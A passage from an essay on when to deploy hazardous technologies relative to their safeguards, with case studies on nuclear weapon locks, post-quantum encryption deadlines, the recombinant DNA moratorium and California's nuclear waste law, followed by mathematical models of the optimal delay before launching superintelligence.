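Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the Sarewitz–Nelson rules as a screening step within a wider choice of technology. That seems the right role for them, because a regulator can use the rules to eliminate a candidate that nobody could test, but not to decide whether a good safeguard in ten years is better than a mediocre one in two.

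### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, meet most of these conditions. Their history shows what can happen when a safeguard arrives after a hazardous technology has been deployed.

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, including some that allied crews would fly or fire. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending more until plans for the locks were under way. This was a kind of deployment gate, a stated point that a technology may not pass until named conditions are met. But this gate required only plans for the locks, and many weapons were already in Europe.

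Kennedy's order of June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands or on their way there. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated in an attached memorandum that the work would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis.

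The locks could not fully protect a weapon that an organised group or a foreign power had seized. Full protection required a weapon that would destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed the mechanism. Some bombs could not easily take the preferred lock and would get a mechanical combination lock in the meantime. The Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon, had no suitable lock at all. Wiesner advised the government to build an electronic lock into the electronics of every future weapon, so that the option would always exist.

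Adding the locks late therefore made them weaker, but Wiesner expected the job to be quick and cheap. Much of the later delay seems to have been organisational. The U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme the government's highest priority that March. In August the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until a feasibility report was ready. Mechanical locks, the interim measure, still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981.

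The Minuteman also had a separate electronic panel that crews used to unlock the missile before launch. Blair (2015), a former launch crew member, reports that until 1977 this panel was set to eight zeros, a code that every crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable or launch a missile. Two documents support Blair's account. A 1973 technical manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist contains no step for entering anything else.

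From 1977, crews had to enter a code that arrived with the launch order. Blair attributes the change partly to money. The Air Force wanted fewer crews, so it decided to let one of the two people on duty sleep, which meant relaxing the rule that they watch each other. Requiring a code made up for the lost supervision, so the people running the missiles finally had a use for the lock.

No unauthorised launch happened during the delay, so it reduced the margin of safety but caused no deaths. But an inspector who checked only whether the Minuteman had an unlocking panel would have judged the safeguard ready about fifteen years too early. As Sandberg says, designers should build security in from the start, and this applies even more to organisations than to machines.

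### Mosca's inequality

An encryption safeguard can be late even if it arrives before the hazard. Much secure communication relies on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key by a method that ordinary computers cannot feasibly reverse, but a large quantum computer could. Eavesdroppers can therefore record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists.

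Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems with long-term secrets have to switch to new encryption well before then. His inequality gives the condition. Let $x$ be the number of years for which data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and $z$ the number of years until a code-breaking machine. The replacement is late if

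$$x + y > z$$

Suppose that data must stay secret for 10 years, replacement takes 8, and the machine arrives in 12. Then $10 + 8 = 18$, and the excess over 12 is six years of exposure. Following individual messages shows what this means:

| Year of sending | Must stay secret until year | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 8 | 18 | 6 |

A message sent today is safe because it will no longer need to be secret when the machine arrives. Messages sent after year 2 will still need to be secret then, and the last ones sent with the old encryption will be exposed for six years. The replacement is finished four years before the machine exists, but it had to be finished by year 2, six years earlier, to protect every message. Moving the longest-lived secrets to the new encryption first would protect many of these messages even if the whole replacement still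 took eight years.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, are usually less urgent. A forger needs the machine on the day of the forgery, so $x$ is close to zero and $y$ alone has to be smaller than $z$. With the same numbers, signatures would be ready four years early.

#### Standards and deadlines

The replacement encryption already exists. In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published three standards for it, FIPS 203 for establishing keys and FIPS 204 and 205 for signatures. Most of the remaining delay is in $y$.

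Adopting a safeguard too quickly is also risky. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* describes SIKE, a candidate for standardisation that two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. Anyone who had rushed to adopt it would have become less secure. Engineers can reduce this risk by running an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both.

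The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires federal agencies to protect key establishment in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and signatures by the end of 2031. National security systems have separate rules. Techzine reports that the order moved earlier deadlines forward by four to five years. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* compares the official calendars:

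| Government | Most important systems | Wider completion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| European Union | 2030 for high-risk uses | 2035 for medium-risk uses |
| United Kingdom | 2031 | 2035 |

NIST has since issued a report to help organisations plan how to adopt the standards (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). The report shows agencies how to put their most sensitive systems first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

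#### How soon the machine might come

Nobody knows $z$, but in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2025), 26 experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. An agency that moves at the end of 2030 will have sent some messages that must stay secret until the end of 2040. By the experts' estimates, a machine that can read them will more likely than not exist by then. The American deadline is therefore probably too late for some ten-year secrets, even if every agency meets it.

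Since that survey, several estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break public-key encryption have become much smaller. They count physical qubits, the computer's hardware units, which make errors so often that many are needed to form one reliable logical qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists an older estimate of about 20 million physical qubits to break RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than half a million could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, another common form, in minutes. That is nearly twenty times fewer than previously estimated for these curves.

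Other designs need even fewer qubits in theory. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) covers machines that use neutral atoms, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) covers a special type of superconducting qubit.

| Source | Hardware | RSA-2048 | 256-bit elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting | – | Under 500,000 |
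| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | Neutral atoms | 67,000–102,000 | 19,000–26,000 |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | Cat qubits | 22,593 | Up to 30,000 |

These numbers are not directly comparable, because qubits of different types are not equivalent and the cat-qubit figure for RSA-2048 doubles to about 45,000 under less favourable assumptions. But the falling estimates show that $z$ can shrink through better mathematics, even if nobody builds a better machine. An organisation that last worked out its inequality a few years ago should do it again.

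Babbush and colleagues tried to give this warning without helping attackers. They withheld their quantum circuits and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. About three months later, in June 2026, an independent group published a construction that needs comparable resources. The delay was short, but the warning was still useful to defenders.

They also describe a risk that the new encryption can't remove. Owners of bitcoin have to move their coins to better-protected addresses, but some owners are dead or have lost their keys, so $c$ will stay below one however good $q$ becomes. About 1.7 million bitcoin sit behind one old type of script that exposes the public key, and dormant, vulnerable coins may total 2.3 million.

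### Two waits with written conditions

A government or profession that decides to wait can write down the conditions for ending the wait. Two examples from the 1970s turned out very differently.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They were most worried about giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and about putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

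About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. Researchers would use sealed cabinets and special laboratories for physical containment, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory for biological containment. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues bred a strain of *E. coli* that bile salts would kill and that needed nutrients rarely found in the human gut. Some participants had hoped for such a strain within weeks, but it took about a year.

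The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. For the middle biological level, tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million cells could preserve an inserted gene under conditions like those outside the laboratory. NIH began relaxing the rules a few years later, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

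In the same month as the NIH guidelines, California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government met a condition about waste. The state's energy commission must find that a demonstrated technology exists for permanently disposing of high-level waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The law does not require a working disposal site at the time of the finding. Only the federal government may regulate radiation hazards, but the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting the state's argument that it was protecting itself from the economic risks of unsolved waste disposal.

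The commission has never made the finding. Congress directed the federal government to begin taking spent fuel in 1998, and later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the plan, and the federal government stopped funding it around 2010. Finland has since built a deep repository for spent fuel, which weakens any claim that the engineering is impossible but doesn't count as American approval. California's law was still in force in 2025, 49 years after it passed, despite attempts to exempt small modular reactors. The Diablo Canyon plant was still running because its construction began before the law.

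Part of the difference is that biological containment meets the second Sarewitz–Nelson condition far better than a waste repository does. Curtiss could test his strain in a laboratory and start from *E. coli* K-12, which biologists had used for decades. A repository has to work for many thousands of years, so any demonstration that it will work depends on geological models and on agreement about how much proof is enough.

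Incentives probably mattered more. The scientists who wanted to resume their experiments could build the safeguard themselves. California's utilities wanted new plants but could not open a federal repository, and nobody in Nevada gained much from helping them. Opponents of nuclear power had no reason to want the condition met. The scientific pause also allowed easier experiments to restart before harder ones, whereas the Californian rule had no such stages.

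Neither outcome proves that the wait was the right length. Critics complained that scientists at Asilomar were judging their own work, and we can't tell from the later record how good their containment was, because the hazard seems to have been small. People who think new reactors were a bad investment can fairly call California's law a success, but it failed as a way of getting a safeguard built. Anyone writing such a condition should check that a specific body has both the power and a reason to meet it, and should set a date for reviewing the condition if nobody does.

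### Bringing a safeguard forward

Solar power is the best-known case of people deliberately speeding up a substitute. Governments and companies supported it for decades while it was much more expensive than fossil fuels, at first because they expected fuel to run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. In symbols, if $P_0$ is the price when total shipments are $Q_0$, then

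$$P = P_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{\log_2 0.8}$$

The price halves after about 3.1 doublings of total shipments, when the total is 8.6 times the original. Ten doublings cut the price by 89%. If total shipments double every two years, the price halves in a little over six years, but subsidies that make shipments double every year shorten that to about three. Buying a safeguard before it is worth its price can therefore make it worth buying sooner.

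This arithmetic assumes that higher volume causes the fall in price. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, since people buy more modules when prices fall. Sandberg also mentions survivorship bias, which arises because analysts tend to study the technologies that succeeded. A buyer therefore can't count on a new safeguard following the same curve.

People adopt a cheap substitute more readily than a protective add-on. They install solar panels to save money even if they don't care about the climate. Buyers of post-quantum encryption pay for protection against a machine that does not exist yet, and Babbush and colleagues note that it uses substantially more computing resources than elliptic curves do. Governments can use their purchasing to give companies a reason to switch. The 2026 executive order calls for a rule that would require federal contractors to adopt the new standards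 by the end of 2030. It also directs NIST to speed up the validation of cryptographic products, since slow validation would delay even willing buyers.

Funding achieves the most where little research has been done, because early work in a new field tends to produce the largest gains. Sandberg considers it a good sign when a safeguard is unglamorous. He is wary of the Manhattan and Apollo projects as models. Each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during a contest with a rival, and few safeguards will get that kind of support.

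### Cures that come after the poison

Some safeguards seem impossible to develop until the hazard exists. Antivenom makers start with venom, and engineers learned from crashes much of what they know about protecting passengers. If a safeguard can only be developed from the hazard, a rule against creating the hazard before the safeguard exists will prevent both.

The strength of this objection depends on how much of the dangerous technology is needed to develop the safeguard. Cryptographers could design post-quantum encryption without a quantum computer because the mathematician Peter Shor had published the method of attack in 1994. Curtiss weakened his bacteria by conventional genetics, so he did not need the experiments that the moratorium had stopped. Researchers can likewise study mirror molecules without creating a mirror bacterium.

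Developers of other safeguards need a sample of the hazard. Vaccine developers, for example, usually need the pathogen or at least its genetic sequence, but they don't need an epidemic. In such cases the rule should allow a laboratory version and forbid its release, but this works only if someone can contain it.

The objection is strongest where people discover the harm only through wide use, because waiting for the complete safeguard would then mean waiting forever. It applies partly even to encryption, since no one can fully test the new standards until large quantum computers exist. Developers can often build a safeguard in advance, but they may have to confirm later that it works.

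### Safeguards and general science

A broader objection is that safeguards come from the same science as hazards, so slowing science slows both. John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them for long. If he was right, holding back dangerous work may also delay safeguards such as vaccines, detectors and new encryption.

Whether a slowdown reduces risk depends on what people slow down. Suppose that science will make engineered pandemics possible in 20 years and provide a good defence 40 years after that, and that each year in between carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 3.9%. If all science runs at half speed, the dangerous period starts later but lasts 80 years, and the risk rises to 7.7%. If regulators delay only the dangerous capability by 20 years, the period shrinks to 20 years and the risk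 falls to 2%. Doubling the speed of all science would also reduce the risk to 2%, but the danger would begin ten years sooner.

These invented figures show why slowing everything is a poor substitute for changing the order, and why some economists favour speed. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth raises the yearly risk but makes society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, so people may live through fewer dangerous years.

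Clancy uses his own model to assess whether speeding up science does more good than harm. The benefits are long-run gains in income and health. In his preferred version, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. The harm comes from a "time of perils", a period that begins when advances in biology let more people engineer dangerous viruses and the yearly risk jumps. Faster science makes both the gains and the perils arrive sooner.

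If extinction is impossible, science comes out ahead unless the new perils raise yearly mortality by more than about 0.15% of the population. That is roughly 12 million deaths a year at today's population, so the threshold is high. Clancy compares it with forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated with subject experts. These were the median estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period:

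| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Even the experts' figures imply losses well below the threshold. As a rough check, if their 8% risk is spread evenly over the 25 years or so to 2050, the pandemic would have to kill nearly half of humanity for losses to average 0.15% a year. Clancy finds that the result holds under various assumptions about population growth, health and the timing of the danger.

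Extinction changes the answer, because it would also destroy the value of every later generation. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' forecasts and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' forecasts would need to value the future far more highly to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but acknowledges that evidence on many of the important questions is scarce.

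His model supports the objection to a general slowdown, at least for people who share his forecasts, but it gives much less reason to oppose waiting for one safeguard. Requiring screening on benchtop DNA printers would inconvenience laboratories somewhat, but nearly all biology research, including research on screening, would continue at full speed. The calculation also covers only biological risks, not those from advanced AI.

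Von Neumann thought that people could keep useful and harmful work apart for perhaps five years in the case of military secrets and less than ten for whole subjects. He took this as proof that separating them was futile. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable now if powerful AI may arrive soon. They would also have been valuable in the encryption example, where the replacement was only six years late.

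## Calculating how long to wait

Safeguards often improve gradually as engineers find and fix faults. The chance that a deployment ends in disaster then falls over the years but never reaches zero, so somebody has to decide when it is low enough. Most models of this decision are about advanced AI, but the simplest one applies to any technology that could either end an ongoing danger or cause a catastrophe.

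### The basic rule

Suppose that people face a background hazard of $m$ a year, which a successful launch of the technology would end. The launch itself has a chance $p$ of ending in catastrophe. This chance starts at $p_0$ and falls at rate $k$ as safety work goes on, so after $t$ years

$$p(t)=p_0e^{-kt}$$

Here $m$ is a state risk and $p$ is a step risk. People come through safely only if they survive both the wait and the launch, and the chance of that is

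$$S(t)=e^{-mt}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right)$$

An extra year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about $kp$. It also costs about $m(1-p)$, because the background hazard may kill people who would have survived the launch. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain is larger than the cost. The two are equal when $kp=m(1-p)$, so people should launch when $p$ has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m}{m+k}$$

If $p_0$ is already below this threshold, they should launch at once. Otherwise the best wait is

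$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_0}{p^*}$$

The condition behind this rule comes from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises it as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here means the chance of a successful launch, $1-p$, which grows at the proportional rate $kp/(1-p)$.

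For example, the launch risk might start at 50% and the background hazard might be 2.5% a year, which is roughly the yearly chance of death for someone expected to live another 40 years.

| Rate of safety progress, $k$ | Threshold for launching | Best wait | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 55.6% | None | 50% |
| 0.03 | 45.5% | 3.2 years | 50% |
| 0.085 | 22.7% | 9.3 years | 61% |
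| 0.2 | 11.1% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |

The wait is longest for the middle values of $k$ in the table, because very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. When $k=1$, safety work removes 63% of the remaining risk each year, so after about three years the launch risk has fallen to 2.4% and there is little left to remove. When $k=0.02$, a year's work lowers the launch risk only from 50% to about 49%, while the year itself carries a 2.5% chance of death, so launching immediately is better than waiting, even at a risk of 50%.

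Launching a few years before or after the best date only slightly lowers the chance of survival. With $k=0.2$, the chance is 72% after five years and 73% after ten, against 74% at the best date. Faster safety work makes a much larger difference. Doubling $k$ to 0.4 raises the chance of survival to 82% and shortens the wait to a little over five years. Someone who can either negotiate over the date or fund the safeguard should probably fund the safeguard, unless the proposed date is far from the best one.

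The rule ignores the value of life before the launch, which is a fair approximation only when life afterwards would be far longer or better. It also assumes that $m$ includes only the hazard that a launch would end. A benchtop DNA printer would end hardly any hazard, so $m$ is close to zero, and under the rule people would wait until the risk had almost disappeared. The printer's benefits are mostly savings of time and money, which the earlier comparison of yearly benefits and harms handles better.

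### Waiting for a single safeguard

Sometimes the launch risk stays the same until one particular safeguard arrives and then drops sharply. A variant of the rule covers this case. Suppose that the safeguard has a constant chance $a$ of arriving each year and would lower the launch risk from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The chance that it arrives before the background hazard strikes is $a/(a+m)$, so waiting is better than launching now if

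$$\frac{a}{a+m}(1-p_1)>1-p_0$$

For example, suppose the safeguard cuts the launch risk from 20% to 2%. With a background hazard of 2.5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if $a$ is above 11%, which means an average wait of less than nine years.

If $a$ is constant, a wait that was worthwhile at the start remains worthwhile however long it has lasted, because the expected time until the safeguard arrives stays the same. In practice, years without progress are evidence that the safeguard is harder to build than people thought. Anyone still waiting after a long delay, as California is for a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste, should estimate $a$ again.

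### Whose losses count

The 2.5% a year is the rate at which individuals die, nearly all from old age and disease, and humanity survives these deaths. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction should instead use the yearly chance that something other than the technology destroys humanity, which is much lower. If that chance is 0.1%, then with a starting risk of 50% and $k=0.2$, the threshold falls from 11.1% to 0.5%, and the best wait rises from 7.5 years to about 23.

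Each date looks bad by the other standard:

| | Launch after 7.5 years | Launch after 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person alive today survives both | 74% | 56% |
| Chance that humanity survives both | 88% | 97% |

Waiting the extra 15 years lowers the risk by nine percentage points, but many of the people alive at the start die before the launch. Two people who agree on how dangerous the technology is and how fast it is becoming safer can therefore still disagree by 15 years about when to launch. The gap is widest when safety progress is slow. With $k=0.02$, somebody counting individual deaths should launch immediately at a 50% risk, while somebody counting only extinction should wait about 118 years.

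Working out both dates settles some of the dispute. In the example with $k=0.2$, both standards support waiting at least seven years and launching no later than the twenty-third. People who disagree about whose losses count can therefore still agree to wait the first seven years, and by then they will know more about $k$.

Binder noticed that this difference may also make safety research less useful. Suppose $k$ is 0.1, so humanity's threshold is about 1%. A government at risk of nuclear attack that puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year has a threshold of about 9%. A published safety technique that lowers the launch risk from 12% to 8% could then persuade the government to launch at eight times the risk humanity should accept. The technique does harm only if the government would otherwise have waited longer, perhaps because a treaty or a more careful rival would have intervened.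 If the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9%, the technique does a little good.

### Speeding up progress as a whole

In a 2015 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Nick Beckstead compared the same two kinds of risk to ask whether slightly faster technological progress across the board would make extinction more or less likely. He started from a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for 5 percentage points. The other 14 points, spread over 85 years, come to about 0.16 points a year. If all progress ran one year ahead, humanity would spend one year less exposed to those other dangers, which would lower the risk from them by about 0.16 points.

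The same speed-up would leave a year less to prepare for AI, and would do net harm if losing that year raised the risk from AI by more than 0.16 points, or about 3.3% of the original 5 points. The basic rule gives nearly the same condition, since a background hazard of 0.16% and a launch risk of 5% balance when $k$ is about 3%. Beckstead's figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the result depends heavily on how much of the total risk comes from AI. If AI accounted for 15 of the 19 points, a relative rise of only 0.3% in the risk from AI would cancel the benefit of a year's speed-up. If anyone was using the year to prepare, their work would surely reduce the risk by more than that.

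Growth economists have since studied the effect of speed more generally. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) analyses state risk with and without a policy response, as well as transition risk, its name for step risk. The paper shows that, with state risk alone, speed can help even without the extra safety spending in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, because a faster society spends fewer years at each dangerous level of technology.

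Transition risk does not shrink in this way. If ten inventions each carry a one-off 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6% whether people make them in ten years or in a hundred. Haste increases this risk only if it makes each invention more dangerous, and $k$ measures the strength of this effect. The case for general acceleration is therefore strongest if most of the danger is state risk and extra preparation time would achieve little.

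#### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) adds the economic benefits that the survival models leave out. As Bostrom describes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant chance of extinction each year. The best duration depends very strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

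A simple version shows why. Suppose that the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. People can switch it off whenever they like and keep the standard of living they have reached, and what they care about is the long period after that. A year of life at today's standard is worth six times a year's consumption. If $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's, let the value of a year of life be

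$$v(c)=6+\ln c$$

Running the AI for another year adds 0.1 to this value and puts 1% of it at risk, so people should stop when the value reaches 10. That takes 40 years. Consumption is then 55 times higher, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%.

Suppose that extra consumption loses its value faster, with $v(c)=7-1/c$. A year of life at today's standard of living is worth the same as before, but no amount of wealth can raise its value above 7. People should then switch the AI off after about four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of 4%. If we keep the original logarithmic value but double the yearly risk to 2%, they should never switch it on. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI to within a factor of two, so a planner can't take a policy directly from such a model.

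Jones also found that people should accept a much larger total risk if AI would reduce mortality as well as raise consumption. This is because an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, while an extra decade of healthy life keeps much more of its value. Bostrom built his 2026 paper around the reduction in mortality.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but waiting too long would also be fatal. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day.

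#### The 97% threshold

He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance $x$ of killing everyone, it increases expected lifespan when

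$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This is true for any $x$ below about 97%. This threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

If people can wait, they should not launch at either level of risk. A patient who would accept an operation with a 97% risk of death when there is no other hope should still postpone it if a better surgeon is arriving next month.

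#### Adding the option to wait

Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall over time, as in the basic rule, but he also counts the years people live before the launch. Let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of death before a launch and $m_1$ the risk after a successful one. Expected remaining life is then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term covers the years before the launch and the second covers the years after it. The best date is when the launch risk reaches

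$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

This is the basic rule with $m_1$ subtracted from the numerator. With his figures, the subtraction makes little difference. For a starting risk of 50% and $k=0.2$, it lengthens the wait from 7.5 years to 7.7. But if superintelligence would extend life only to 60 years, the wait becomes 13 years. With slow progress of $k=0.02$, the smaller extension changes the result from an immediate launch to a wait of about 50 years.

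The tables in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measure safety progress as the percentage of the remaining risk that a year's work removes. With progress of 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. Most waits are under ten years, except when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The wait of 14.3 years listed for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year seems to be a misprint, because the formula in the paper's appendix gives about 31 years.

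#### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

He then adds three features in turn. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, to represent people caring less about the distant future. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33, and 40 years are worth about 18. Someone with a now-or-never choice would then accept a 44% risk instead of 97%. The long life after a launch counts for much less, so people have less reason to hurry.

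The second feature makes life after a launch twice as good as life now. This favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point. Even if the prize were infinitely good, people would still do better to wait whenever the risk was above

$$\frac{m_0+\rho}{m_0+\rho+k}$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate. Without discounting, this limit is exactly the basic rule, $m/(m+k)$. A better prize also changes the effect of discounting. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, impatient people want it sooner, so a higher discount rate can bring the launch forward.

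The third feature is risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom represents this by raising discounted lifespan to the power of 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics. Doubling the discounted lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is worth less than the life already expected.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for four combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress. Each row keeps the features of the rows above it.

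| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| With life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

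Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the basic pattern. That fits the column for 50% risk and 10% progress, where every wait is between about 7 and 11 years, but it fits the two columns with slow progress poorly. In the slow-progress column with a starting risk of 50%, the best policy changes from launching today to waiting 29 years and back again, depending on assumptions about patience and quality of life that reasonable people could dispute.

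The waits also leave risks that most people would find alarming. With risk aversion included and a starting risk of 50%, the launch happens when the chance of killing everyone is still 20.6% if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, or about 4% if it removes half.

#### A short pause after the capability exists

So far safety has improved at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks the rate will jump when developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system instead of its weaker predecessors, and may be able to use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easiest problems.

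He divides the time after that point into four phases. In a typical scenario, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% from then on. The first phase cuts the risk by about 30%, and by the end of the second, after 1.3 years, 48% of the original risk has gone. The next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains.

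Under these assumptions the best pause is usually short. If the system is available immediately, the best pause is 1.3 years when the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years when it is 80%. These numbers recur throughout the tables because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. Someone who expected the rapid phases to last three years would probably get a pause of about three years. The model therefore supports pausing for as long as safety work is unusually productive, but gives little independent evidence about how long that will be.

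In the model, people can also choose how quickly to reach the capability. Suppose reaching it would normally take ten years, safety improves by 5% a year, and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If people can't change the ten years, the best policy is to pause for under four months at the end. If they can, the best policy is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means getting the capability as fast as possible and then pausing for 1.3 years.

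The launch risk is about 10.5% on the fast route and 8.3% on the slow one, but the fast route is nine years shorter. For a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, the risk of dying during nine more years of waiting far outweighs the two-point difference in launch risk. For humanity, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, those nine years add less than one point, so the slow route is safer. The advice to pause after reaching the capability is fairly robust, because both the person and humanity benefit from doing the work on safeguards when it is most productive. Only somebody who gives heavy weight to the deaths of existing people has a strong reason to hurry before then.

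The best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. The yearly risk of death might double if weaker AI systems had already made biological weapons easier to build. In the scenario where the system is available immediately and the starting risk is 20%, that doubling cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. If medicine instead reduced mortality to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

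#### Safety tests

In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. When it first becomes available, the chance of catastrophe may be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Developers run a test each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing a test.

Such a test is crude but informative. The seven possible risks average 50%. If developers could run a test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a fail would raise it to about 80%. The test is much worse at separating moderate risks, because a system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten.

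When tests are available, developers do better with a policy that depends on the results than with a fixed launch date. They launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. Bostrom compares the best policy of this kind with the best fixed date for eight scenarios. In one, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The overall result is better in both cases, because in the second the time saved outweighs the added risk. But the gain exists only if the people in charge will delay after a failure, which a company that has already announced its launch date may be unwilling to do.

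### Objections to the model

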